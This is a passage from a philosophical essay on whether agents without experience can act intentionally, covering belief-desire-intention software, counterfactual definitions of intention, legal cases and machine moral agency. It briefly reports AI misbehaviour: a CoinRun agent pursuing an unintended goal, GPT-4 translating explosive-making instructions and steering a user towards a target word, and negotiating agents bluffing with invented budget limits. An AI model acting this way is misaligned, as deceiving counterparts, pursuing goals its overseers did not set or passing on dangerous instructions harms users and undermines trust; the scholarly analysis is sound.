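But this reply changes the objection from the claim that each intentional act needs its own conscious intention to the claim that only a being that is conscious at some time can act intentionally. Anyone who defends the new claim has to explain what consciousness at one time contributes to an act at another. We know that pedalling gave the bicycle momentum, and that a push from behind would have done the same. Nobody has explained nearly as precisely what consciousness gives an agent.

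Perhaps people adopt their larger goals consciously. The driver decided to go home, and her many small movements on the way serve that decision. But while she is thinking about something else, the decision guides her only as a stored state that keeps the route and destination available, and a machine can have a stored state that does the same job. The objector could insist that only a state with a conscious origin counts as an intention, but so far has given no argument that the state's origin should settle the question.

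Another suggestion is that a conscious being stands ready to notice and intervene. If the car starts to skid, the driver's attention returns to the road immediately. This readiness is a real part of her control over the car, and Parks lacked it. But it requires that information about the skid reach the processes by which she plans and decides, which is a matter of access. These experiments can't show whether the information must also *feel* like something. Libet and colleagues started from the premise that only the person herself can observe her experience, so experimenters have to rely on her report. She must have access to an experience to report it, so an experimenter who sorts acts by what people report is sorting them by access, and can only assume that the feeling was present exactly when access was.

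## Definitions of intention that leave consciousness out: software, causal models and courts since 1990

Since 1990 computer scientists have written definitions of intention that are exact enough to program or calculate. Libet's students could report when they felt a wish to move, but engineers who want a program to have intentions can't start from a feeling, so they have to specify what an intention does. Similarly, judges can't observe a defendant's experience, so they have to infer what she intended from what she did. None of the definitions discussed here mentions experience, and an objector can reply that what they define isn't intention.

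### Software that keeps its commitments

In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published *Intention is choice with commitment*, which turned ideas from Bratman's theory of plans into formal logic. Their basic notion is a persistent goal. An agent has one if it believes that something is not yet the case, wants it to become the case, and keeps wanting this until it believes at least one of the following:

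1. It has reached the goal.
2. It can never reach the goal.
3. Its reason for having the goal no longer holds.

An agent intends to do something if it has a persistent goal of having done it while believing that it was about to do it. The belief condition rules out doing it unknowingly.

In one version of the example, the backup program decides at noon to delete the old backup at midnight. If someone clears the disk during the afternoon, the program's goal is already met and it drops the plan. It also drops the plan if the file is permanently locked or the user cancels the job. Otherwise it keeps the plan.

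Cohen and Levesque also wanted to separate what an agent intends from what it merely expects. A woman who intends to have a tooth filled may expect the treatment to hurt. If the dentist uses a painless method, she won't seek pain elsewhere, so pain was never one of her persistent goals.

During the 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed the best-known architecture for programs of this kind, which computer scientists call belief-desire-intention software. As Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, describes them, these models represent an agent's states explicitly, and the agent selects intentions, based on its beliefs, in order to satisfy its desires. A typical program repeats a cycle:

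1. It updates its beliefs with new information, for instance that the disk is 98% full.
2. It generates options, such as deleting a file or asking the user.
3. It chooses an option and commits to a plan for carrying it out.
4. It executes the next step of the plan.
5. It drops any intention that it has fulfilled or can't fulfil, decides whether to reconsider the rest, and starts again.

Engineers have to decide how readily the program should reconsider its plans in the last step. In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff tested agents in a simulated world that changed while the agents worked. Agents that rarely reconsidered their plans did better when the world changed slowly, and agents that reconsidered often did better when it changed fast. So the stored commitment affects what the program does and how well it does it. The commitment is also part of the computation, so it is hard to argue that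 an intention of this kind has no effect because the program only executes computations.

A better criticism is that "intention" in these programs means something related to the everyday notion but not nearly as rich. Will Bridewell of the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory makes this criticism in detail in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*. Bridewell points out that if we know someone's plans, we can predict which objects and events will matter to her. A driver who is trying to find a radio station may miss her exit because the intention has drawn her attention to the radio. A belief-desire-intention program may have no such connection between its plans and what it notices.

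This is fair, but it gives little support to the missing-ingredient claim. Everything on Bridewell's list is something an intention does, not a feeling. Examples are directing attention, coordinating later plans and correcting a movement that goes wrong. Engineers could try to add every item, and Bridewell wants them to.

### A test for what an agent intends

An engineer can find the intentions of a belief-desire-intention program by looking where the program stores them. Systems that learn from data usually have no such place. Another group of definitions therefore identifies an agent's intentions by what the agent would have done in different circumstances.

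The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed one of these. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, starts from the idea that someone intends a result if she would not have acted had her act made no difference to it. To make this exact, let EU(*a*) be the expected utility of an action *a*, which is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. An agent who does *a* intends to affect an outcome *O* if there is an alternative action *b* such that

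EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it)

In other words, once *O* is taken care of, the agent has no further reason to prefer *a*.

People often act for several reasons at once, which complicates the definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, the man would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. When each death is tested separately, he seems to intend neither. The definition therefore lets *O* be part of a larger set of outcomes that passes the test together, as long as no smaller part of the set passes by itself. The two deaths pass together, so he intends both.

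*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refined the definition so that it picks out particular results. When a patient dies during a risky operation, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Informally, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed under it. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light the fire if something else were going to destroy the car. So he intends to collect the money, and the loss of the car is a side effect.

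The same test works on the backup program, which gets 10 points for finishing the job and loses 1 for deleting the backup.

| What would have happened anyway | Delete | Do nothing | Did the program intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The space becomes free | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| The backup is lost but still fills the disk | 9 | 0 | No |

If the space had been free anyway, the program could have finished the job without deleting anything, so doing nothing would have scored 10. It would not have deleted the backup, so it intended to free the space. If a fault had already made the old backup unreadable but the file still took up room, deleting it would still have scored 9 and doing nothing 0 (or −1, if the program counts the loss however it happens). The program would still have deleted the file, so the loss of the backup was a side effect.

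The answer depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. If something had removed the whole file from the disk, the space would have been free too, and doing nothing would have scored at least 9. By this test, the program intended to remove the file but did not intend to lose its contents, although it couldn't do one without the other. This resembles Anscombe's view that an act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Lawyers often count such side effects as *indirectly* intended. For example, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends the passengers' deaths, even if she would be glad to see them survive. Ward and colleagues set out to define only direct intention, which requires that the agent want the result.

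The answer also depends on which alternatives we consider. If we compare deletion only with asking the user, free space no longer explains the choice, because asking would free the space too. The wait takes 4 off the score for asking, which would otherwise be 10, so by this comparison the program intended to avoid waiting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention can depend on the comparison in this way. In one of their cases, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both results. Compared with an equally well-paid job that people expected him to take, he intends only to impress her. We ordinarily explain actions in much the same way, since "Why did you do that?" usually means "Why did you do that and not something else?"

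### What the agent believes

Ward and colleagues base the calculation on the agent's own model of the world. They prove that, on their definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in that model. In an old example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him is so nervous that he loses control and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him in this way because he didn't believe that the pedestrian was his uncle.

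Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal differently with Davidson's climber, whose frightening thought makes him let go of the rope. They count an action as intended only if the agent had at least one alternative and none of the alternatives had a higher expected utility. They argue that the climber had no alternative when he let go, so he didn't do it intentionally. That verdict is right, but it follows only because whoever builds the model leaves out the alternatives. The model doesn't explain why fear removes a man's alternatives while an ordinary desire doesn't.

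The psychologists Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people expect someone who acts intentionally to be aware of what she is doing. This is awkward for definitions that leave consciousness out, but the role of belief also helps here. Bridewell gives the example of Amelia, who wants to give away her old coat but can't find it. She takes a box of other things to the donation centre, not knowing that her mother has already put the coat inside. She intended to donate the coat and did donate it, but she didn't donate it intentionally.

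Ward and colleagues' definition leads to the same verdict without mentioning awareness, so this case doesn't by itself support the missing-ingredient claim. Amelia didn't believe the coat was in the box, so as she saw it, carrying the box would not donate the coat. Her missing belief is enough to explain the case, whatever she was feeling. Bridewell suggests that software might meet the awareness condition just by being able to report which intentions it is carrying out, which is a matter of access consciousness.

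### Inferring intention from behaviour

Because it is hard to find out what beliefs about the world a trained system has, if it has any, Ward and colleagues add a purely behavioural definition. Under it, a system intended an outcome if it changes what it does when an experimenter guarantees that outcome, subject to the same rule against adding irrelevant outcomes to the set. They prove that this definition agrees with the one based on beliefs if the system always makes the best choice under any change in its circumstances, and departs from its original behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

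They apply it to an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of the trained program, it ran past the coin to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the program's behaviour, so it did not intend to get the coin, or at least getting the coin was not enough of a reason for its behaviour. Another version, trained with the coin in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was close by, so that version did intend to get the coin.

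The first version is a problem for the claim that a machine's purpose is borrowed from its makers. The designers rewarded it for collecting coins, but it learned to reach the end of the level, which nobody had wanted for its own sake. If its behaviour had a purpose, that purpose can't have come from what its makers wanted.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it that its goal was to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When they changed the question so that the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it went on hinting. By the test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple". In another version, they told it that the user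 would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the user towards "monkey" first and, once the user had said it, towards "banana".

In another test, a user asked GPT-4 to translate into English a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the experimenters added that the user already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Guaranteeing that the user had this knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so on a naive reading it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the new sentence named the explosive. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the new sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. If the second explanation is right, they say, GPT-4 may have taught the user intentionally.

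An experimenter guarantees an outcome for a language model by adding words to the prompt, and those words can have effects of their own, so it is difficult to keep everything else the same. The results are also demonstrations with a few prompts, which are weak evidence of how reliably GPT-4 behaves this way. The banana tests are more convincing than the others because the apple is a control. Both changes to the prompt added a fruit, but GPT-4 stopped only when the added fruit was the one it had been told to aim at.

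Like Dennett's intentional stance, the behavioural definition applies to systems as simple as a thermostat. Ward and colleagues accept that it is very broad, but answer that it fits a system better the more that system resembles an agent that chooses well in many circumstances, which makes intention a matter of degree.

### The trading programs in Quoine

Courts have had to settle disputes caused by acts that nobody specifically intended. On 19 April 2017, parts of a cryptocurrency exchange run by the Singapore company Quoine malfunctioned. B2C2, a firm that traded on the exchange, had a program that offered to sell the currency ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price, when there were hardly any other orders. Quoine's software automatically began closing other customers' positions and placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's.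 Nobody on either side knew about the trades before the programs completed them. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued.

In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), heard in the Singapore International Commercial Court, Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would pay so much. Because programs had made the trades, the judge had to decide whose knowledge counted. He treated the programs as having no minds of their own and looked instead to the knowledge and intention of the programmer, which the law firm Kingsley Napley calls one of the most interesting parts of the judgment.

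A majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed in 2020. It reasoned that a deterministic program, which always produces the same output from the same input, "can (and generally will) only do what the programmer has programmed it to do". This is very close to the version of Lovelace's remark that Turing disputed. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, while the majority also considered what he knew up to the moment of the contract. Without this change, a programmer could discover a mistake later, leave the program running to profit from it, and escape the consequences.

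The majority found that B2C2's programmer neither knew nor had reason to know of the buyers' mistake, and held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. It refused to ask what the two sides would have agreed at an imaginary meeting on a trading floor, because they had chosen to trade through programs. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented.

The decision applies the borrowed-purpose claim, at least to knowledge, but it is weak evidence that the claim is true. The judges were deciding whether a contract was valid, which depended on what someone knew about a mistake, so they didn't have to decide whether the program sold the ether on purpose. Their reasoning also relies on inferring what a programmer had in mind from what the program did. That method could give the wrong answer for a system like the CoinRun program, which learned a goal its makers hadn't wanted.

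### Treating conduct as intentional for legal purposes

Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue more broadly in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that legal intent was never simply a person's inner state. A man who signs a contract to sell his farm and later claims he was joking may still have to sell if the buyer reasonably took him seriously. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing their employees' knowledge or intentions to them. In American tort law, a person can count as intending a harm she didn't want if she knew it was substantially certain to follow. By that standard, someone who deleted the backup would have intended to lose its contents, though the counterfactual test would not count the loss as directly intended.

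Gervais and Nay therefore ask when the law *should* treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and they propose five factors:

- how far the system takes the initiative and selects its own means
- whether it keeps to a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its designers have made it likely that people will rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, for example because children use it

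They would let the answer vary by branch of law, and in criminal law they refuse to attribute a guilty mind to the system. Responsibility always goes to the people who develop, deploy or use it.

Gervais and Nay report two experiments to support the first two factors. In one, an AI agent had to set up a web server with user authentication while the experimenters introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted files. In 50 trials, the agent never replaced its goal, even when it gave up. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and it completed the task most often when all four kinds of fault occurred together. Gervais and Nay think this was because small fixes didn't work in that case, so the agent had to change its whole approach. In the other experiment, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They always reached agreement, and they bluffed without being told to,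 for instance by inventing budget limits.

The server experiment is reasonable evidence that the agent's behaviour had the flexible structure that Frankfurt called purposive. But Gervais and Nay don't name the model they tested, and another AI system, Claude Code, designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human guidance. They also left out the most informative test, which was to start the agent with the server already running and see whether it left the server alone. That would have shown more directly whether the agent was aiming at a working server.

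Only the first two factors concern how purposeful the system's conduct is. The others concern the public, the designers and the limits of what anyone can explain. So the same program, unchanged internally, could count as acting intentionally when it advises teenagers but not when it plays chess with adults. Gervais and Nay accept this because they are defining a legal tool and say their factors do not establish intent "metaphysically".

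A court's refusal to attribute an intention doesn't show that there isn't one, just as a corporation's conviction doesn't show that it has a mind. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as agents that lack intentions but create risks, and would hold the people behind them to standards such as reasonable care. That may well be better law, but it doesn't settle whether the programs have intentions. Gervais and Nay note that courts have generally made owners and keepers liable for what animals do, without attributing intent to the animal, but a dog still digs up a bone on purpose.

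### Is this only "as-if" intention?

An objector can say that all these definitions describe behaving *as if* one had intentions. Searle used the phrase "as-if intentionality" for cases such as calling a dry lawn thirsty. Ward uses similar wording, calling AI systems agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. On the objector's view, the backup program fits the pattern of intending to free space but does not intend anything.

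The best reply starts from what people use the concept of intention for. We call a result intended to distinguish a person's aim from its side effects and her plans from passing whims. This also helps us predict what she will do if her first attempt fails or someone else gets the job done first. The definitions draw these distinctions, often correctly, as with Bob's garage and Amelia's coat. A dry lawn doesn't try another way of getting water when the sprinkler breaks. If a program passes every such test, the objector needs to say what it still lacks that makes its intention only "as if".

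Philosophers who think that believing or intending something just is being disposed to act in certain ways will say there is no difference between having a belief or intention and acting as if one had it. Others, Ward notes, require the system to have internal representations of the right kind. For them there is a difference, but it depends on those representations, which researchers can look for inside the machine, and not on what the machine feels.

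The objector could compare these definitions to litmus paper, which distinguishes acids from alkalis although acidity does not consist in turning paper red. A pattern of behaviour might likewise be a reliable sign of intention in people without being what intention is. The comparison rightly shows that a definition can get the cases right and still be wrong. But chemists can say what acidity is and how it turns the paper red. An objector who says that intention is a felt state should be able to explain how the feeling makes Bob leave his garage alone once the insurer has paid. His beliefs about the money and how much he wants it already seem to explain that.

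The more serious limitation is that the definitions take beliefs and desires, or numerical versions of them, for granted. Cohen and Levesque start with an agent that has beliefs and goals. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start with probabilities and utilities, and even the behavioural test is most reliable for a system that we can describe as having them. If the definitions are right, someone who has beliefs and desires needs no further feeling to form an intention. But an objector can accept this and still say that the backup program intends nothing, because a 10 in a table of scores isn't a desire.

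## Whether an agent without experience can act for reasons: the debate since 2004

Even if a number in a table of scores isn't a desire, it doesn't follow that a desire must be felt. Since 2004, philosophers of computing have argued about what a machine would need to have reasons of its own. Most of them asked whether a machine could be a moral agent, which usually means one we can hold responsible for its actions. Being a moral agent requires more than acting on purpose. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear behaves purposefully but doesn't deserve moral blame. So even if only conscious beings can deserve blame, a machine without consciousness might still act on purpose.

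### Agency without mental states

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, tried to avoid the question of machine minds altogether. They proposed three criteria for being an agent:

- interactivity: the system changes its state in response to a stimulus
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its states change

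The backup program could meet all three without having beliefs, desires or feelings. It might react to a warning that the disk is full, start a clean-up at midnight by its own clock, and raise the penalty for deletion whenever a user complains.

Whether the program is an agent depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features we choose to observe. Someone who sees only which files disappear will find that the program's rules have changed since last month, and at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. An engineer who reads the code may see one fixed rule that adds 1 to the penalty after each complaint, and at that level the program is not adaptable and so not an agent.

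They define morality by a threshold on something observable, such as the number of still-needed files a user loses. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. They call this "mind-less morality" and distinguish it from responsibility, so a program could be evil without being to blame for anything. *Do others mind?* also argues against reserving moral agency for entities with internal mental states.

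An objector can accept nearly all of this. Floridi and Sanders claim only that we can discuss the program's conduct without settling whether it intends to delete anything. Their concept may help people who monitor software, but it is closer to the engineer's sense of "agent" than to the philosopher's.

### The intending to act

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, kept the traditional requirement of mental states. On her account, an action must meet five conditions:

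1. The agent has mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an *intending to act*.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The mental states cause this outward event.
4. The event has an effect on the world.
5. The effect is on someone who can be harmed or helped.

The fifth condition concerns morality, and an action can be intentional without meeting it. A woman who deletes a blurred photograph that nobody cares about does so on purpose, though she neither harms nor helps anyone. Johnson thinks computers meet every condition except the one about mental states.

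Johnson explains the intending to act with an example. John and Jack both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and have a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack doesn't. Only John formed an intending to act, and Johnson attributes this difference to their freedom. She admits that such freedom is somewhat mysterious, but holds that morality makes no sense without it.

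Bratman's plans also add something to belief and desire, but nothing mysterious. If two copies of the backup program score their options equally and only one has settled on deleting the file, only that one will delete it. Johnson would reply that the program didn't settle on deletion freely. Her argument would then depend on freedom rather than felt experience, and would have the awkward consequence that if human choices are determined, no one has ever acted intentionally.

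Some computers aren't deterministic either. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether they are, or will be, non-deterministic in the way that matters morally. She concludes that computers can never be moral agents, but her answer only supports suspending judgement about future machines.

Johnson says that computers have "intentionality". She means that their designers have set them up to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, which is close to what Searle called derived intentionality. A landmine also has intentionality in this sense. If a child steps on one years after a war, it explodes because of what its designer and the soldiers who laid it did, although none of them intended to kill that child. Johnson holds that designer, artefact and user act together. She says the same about a program that breaks into computers and learns the best way into each kind, because "it learns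 as it was programmed to learn".

Her argument here is largely about responsibility. She warns that people who design and release a program they don't fully understand are taking a risk, and they may well be to blame for what it does. But unlike the mine, which explodes under any sufficient weight, the program changes its approach according to what has worked. That difference matters to whether the program pursues a goal, even if it doesn't change the designer's responsibility.

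### Reasons of the computer's own

Johnson took her conditions from earlier work with Thomas Powers, who later reached the opposite conclusion. In *On the Moral Agency of Computers* (2013), Powers argued that a computer could in principle act for its own reasons. Like Davidson, he wanted states that cause the behaviour they explain, and he wasn't recommending Dennett's intentional stance.

Suppose a robot kills a man called Jones. It contains a representation of where Jones is standing, a representation that he is to be killed, and a command to use lethal force. Powers thinks we would be tempted to treat the killing as something the robot did if these states caused it in the ordinary running of the software, but not if an electrical surge flipped some circuits and the robot's arm swung into Jones.

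Powers distinguishes external intentional states, such as sentences on a screen, from internal ones, which would be the computer's own reasons. The designers of a thermostat or a map give it external intentionality. It is harder to say how anyone could tell that a computer's states are internal. Powers instead asks what evidence we could have that they aren't meaningful to the computer. We have direct access only to our own reasons, and learn about other people's from what they say and do.

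He also argues that we shouldn't expect to find reasons by inspecting circuits. If neuroscientists showed a man a scan of his brain to explain his strange behaviour, they wouldn't have shown him his reasons, which are things like beliefs and desires. This is a good reply to the claim that a computational explanation leaves nothing more to explain, but it doesn't establish that the computer has any reasons. We can't prove that a pocket calculator's states mean nothing to it either, and that isn't evidence that they mean something.

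Powers points out that a book has contents although it isn't conscious. By his own distinction, though, those contents are external, since they mean something only to the book's readers. The example therefore leaves open whether *internal* content needs consciousness, which is what the objector and Powers disagree about. A chess program is a better example because, unlike a book, it uses its representations to choose what to do. Powers cites Herbert Simon's view that such a program represents the pieces on the board and shows by its moves that it intends to win.

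### From acting to pride and shame

Himma's *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* also begins with action. He describes agents as intentional beings that perform acts. Dogs and people perform acts, but a tree that grows leaves does not, because the leaves don't result from an act by the tree. A manufactured thing could be an agent if it met the same criteria as a dog.

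Moral agency requires two further capacities. The agent must choose its acts freely, unlike someone drugged by another person into uncontrollable rage. It must also know right from wrong, which involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles and seeing when they apply. Himma concedes that neither condition explicitly includes consciousness, but thinks it reasonable to suppose that both require it. In support, he argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.

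That reason concerns accountability. A dog that fetches a stick does so on purpose whether or not it can feel shame, so the argument doesn't extend to action in general. Extending it would require showing that only conscious beings can have the intentional states that give rise to actions. Even for accountability, the argument is open to dispute. Semler grants that praising a being without feelings in order to make it happy would be pointless, but argues that such a being could still be praiseworthy if it helped a stranger because helping was right.

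### Groups that intend

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that some organised groups have beliefs and intentions of their own, although the groups themselves feel nothing. A group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three people own a bakery and have agreed to open a second shop if they can afford it, there is enough demand and they can find staff.

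| | Affordable? | Enough demand? | Staff available? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the owners vote on each condition and let those votes decide, the company will open the shop, although every owner thinks at least one condition isn't met. The company's plan to open the shop explains why it then signs a lease and orders ovens, but we can't find that plan by asking which owners think opening the shop is a good idea.

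The usual reply is that the owners are conscious. They agreed to the voting rule, and one of them has to sign the lease. As Semler notes, advocates of a consciousness requirement can say that group agency arises from the consciousness of the members. She therefore doesn't rest her case on groups or assume that they are agents in their own right.

This reply shows that the bakery isn't an example of intention with no consciousness anywhere. But it creates a problem for anyone who thinks that whoever has an intention must feel it, because the company has the plan and feels nothing. An objector can deny that the company intends anything beyond what its owners intend. If she instead says that the owners' consciousness is enough for the company to have intentions, she has to explain why the consciousness of a program's designers and users isn't enough for the program to have them. She may answer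 that owners are parts of a company while designers aren't parts of a program, but it isn't obvious why that should matter.

### Zombies and the pull of reasons

David Chalmers's philosophical zombie is an exact functional duplicate of a person, but has no conscious experience. A zombie duplicate of the woman hailing a taxi would see the taxi, in the sense that light from it would guide the zombie's movements, and would raise its arm. If someone asked why, it would say it wanted to get home. If it touched a hot stove, it would scream and pull its hand away without feeling pain.

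Most tests philosophers of action have proposed would count the zombie as raising its arm intentionally. It can answer Anscombe's question "Why?", it would lower its arm if the taxi drove off, and it wouldn't have signalled if a taxi had already stopped. On Searle's later view it has no intentions, because none of its states could become conscious. The example can't settle which view is right, since people tend to judge it by the theory they already hold. But anyone who says that the woman acts intentionally and the zombie doesn't must accept a difference between them that would never show in their behaviour.

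Some philosophers think zombies are impossible because anything that worked exactly like a person would be conscious. If they are right, the missing-ingredient claim could never apply to a machine that duplicated all of a person's functions, but it could still apply to present software, which nobody considers such a duplicate.

Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies", which lack autonomy and can't respond to reasons because they aren't sentient. According to Semler, she holds that a moral agent has to feel the pull of the reasons that motivate it. When people consider an action, they imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves them. They needn't have felt every kind of pain, but they need some sense of what pleasure and pain are.

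Véliz is writing about moral competence, but her view also implies that if only a felt pull could move an agent, nothing the zombie did would be for a reason. Yet a man may return a ladder because he promised to, and feel nothing about it. Semler adds that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, the theory that people act only for their own benefit, which the hedonistic version takes to be pleasure. If people sometimes act just because something is right, a felt reward isn't the only thing that can move them. Véliz can reply that the man with the ladder has at least felt pleasure and pain on other occasions.

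### Beliefs, desires and intentions that nobody feels

That reply relies on Semler's distinction between having a capacity and exercising it. A woman sitting in an armchair can have the ability to swim, though she needs water to exercise it. She may have needed lessons to learn, but she doesn't need a teacher each time she swims. Similarly, consciousness could be necessary for being an agent without playing a part in each act. The example of absent-minded driving leaves that possibility open, and Semler wants to rule it out by showing that a being could have the capacity for intentional action without ever having been conscious.

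Her argument has three steps:

1. An intentional action is one that beliefs, desires and intentions cause in the right way.
2. Some beliefs, desires and intentions have no felt character.
3. So a being that never feels anything could have all three, and could act intentionally.

Her example is Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country. It would be odd to say that this belief feels like something. Kaitlyn relies on it when she takes her passport to Zurich, without necessarily being aware that she holds it. The main theories of belief don't mention feelings. Representationalists say that believing something requires an internal representation of it, interpretationists that it requires the right pattern of behaviour, and functionalists that it requires a state with the right causes and effects.

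Desires are harder to attribute to an agent without experience, because wanting often feels like something. Semler's example is Thea, who wants a marker only so that she can write on a whiteboard, and needn't feel any longing for it. Her wider goal of sharing her knowledge needn't have a particular feel either. On the most popular theory, which goes back to Hume, a desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action.

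Theories that define desire by pleasure are an exception. Semler objects that satisfying a desire causes pleasure, and a cause is distinct from its effect. This objection works against the view that a desire *is* the pleasure of getting what one wants. It works less well against the view that to want something is to be disposed to enjoy getting it, because that disposition exists before the pleasure. A being that can't enjoy anything couldn't have such a disposition, so an objector who accepts this theory has a real argument against machine intention. But she also has to explain how people can want things they know will give them no pleasure.

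Semler's example of intention is Ambre raising her arm. Her arm may feel heavy, but Semler denies that there is anything it is like to *intend* to raise it. If an intention is a plan, as Bratman thought, it has more to do with working out means to an end than with feeling.

The examples of Kaitlyn and Thea don't by themselves show that a wholly unfeeling agent could have beliefs and desires. Some banknotes stay in a drawer and never buy anything, but if no banknote could ever buy anything, none of them would be money. Perhaps an unfelt belief is likewise a belief only because it belongs to someone who also has conscious ones. Semler has to answer this objection with the theories of belief and desire, which don't require a felt state anywhere in the system. If one of those theories is right, the inference from some unfelt states to a wholly unfeeling agent holds, but if they are all wrong,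 the examples can't support it.

Semler claims only to have given a plausible account and shifted the burden of proof. She considers the reply that only a special class of intentional actions, the *conscious* ones, makes someone a genuine moral agent. She responds that advocates of this view would have to explain what makes conscious actions special, and might also have to exclude everything that ordinary people do without awareness.

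Semler also mentions Sebastián (2021), who holds that moral agents need first-person representations to be aware of their own actions but doesn't say whether such representations require experience. Baker left much the same question open in her argument.

### Does content come from experience?

The most serious challenge to Semler comes from phenomenal intentionality, the theory that mental states can be about something only because of experience. On this theory, a being that feels nothing has no thoughts, however cleverly it behaves. Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, calls this a minority view that had recently gained support. He contrasts it with the dominant view, functional intentionality, which holds that a system believes it is raining if one of its states carries the information that it is raining and functions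 as a belief.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended the minority view in 2002, arguing that thinking has a feel of its own, apart from any images or inner speech that go with it. Someone who hears "The chicken is ready to eat" may take it to be about dinner or about a hungry bird, and the two readings feel different although the words sound the same. Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici later developed theories on which all original content comes from experience, and unfelt states have at most derivative content.

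Applied to machines, the argument runs:

1. To intend something, a being must have states that are about it in their own right.
2. Only experience can give a being states of this kind.
3. The machine has no experience.
4. So the machine has nothing to intend with.

This version of the missing-ingredient claim has a clear advantage over the others because it includes an account of what consciousness contributes. On this view, the feeling makes the agent's states be about the action, rather than adding an extra push towards it. If stored plans get their content from conscious thoughts, this version would also explain how consciousness at one time could matter to a later act.

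The main evidence for the second premise is that functional facts seem to leave content unsettled. W. V. O. Quine imagined someone who says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and Quine thought that the speaker's behaviour could not settle which, because we could always reinterpret the rest of her language to fit. He accepted that there was no fact of the matter. Advocates of phenomenal intentionality think we plainly do have thoughts about rabbits and not about their parts, so something besides behaviour must settle what our thoughts are about.

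The kind of test that shows whether the backup program picks files by age or by size can't distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because the two always appear together.

Anderson illustrates the problem with Robby, a robot he stipulates is not conscious. Its owner sends it to a distant planet to mine a medicine, C1. When the market for C1 collapses, he moves Robby to another planet, where the conditions distort its sensors so that they detect a valuable solvent, C2. Robby now reports 4 kilograms of C1 about half a metre down when there are 40 pounds of C2 at least 50 feet down. The owner buys a cheap translation module and fits it between Robby's language centre and its voice, so that its reports come out true. A second module translates what Robby hears in the opposite direction. Robby's central system produces "I love mining C1", while everyone else hears "I love mining C2".

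It is hard to say which chemical Robby wants, because it is unclear whether the modules are part of him. Anderson compares Robby with Sally, a woman whose kidnapper takes her to another planet and fits her with similar devices. She believes she is growing flowers, which she loves, but she is really mining C2 for him. Anderson finds it offensive to say that the kidnapper has merely repaired a fault in how her words connect with the world.

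He argues that moral status distinguishes Sally. On the utilitarian theory he uses for the purpose, she has this status because she can suffer and be happy. He concludes that a machine is not a candidate for having beliefs unless we can wrong it. The argument about intention therefore depends on one about moral status, and through that on consciousness.

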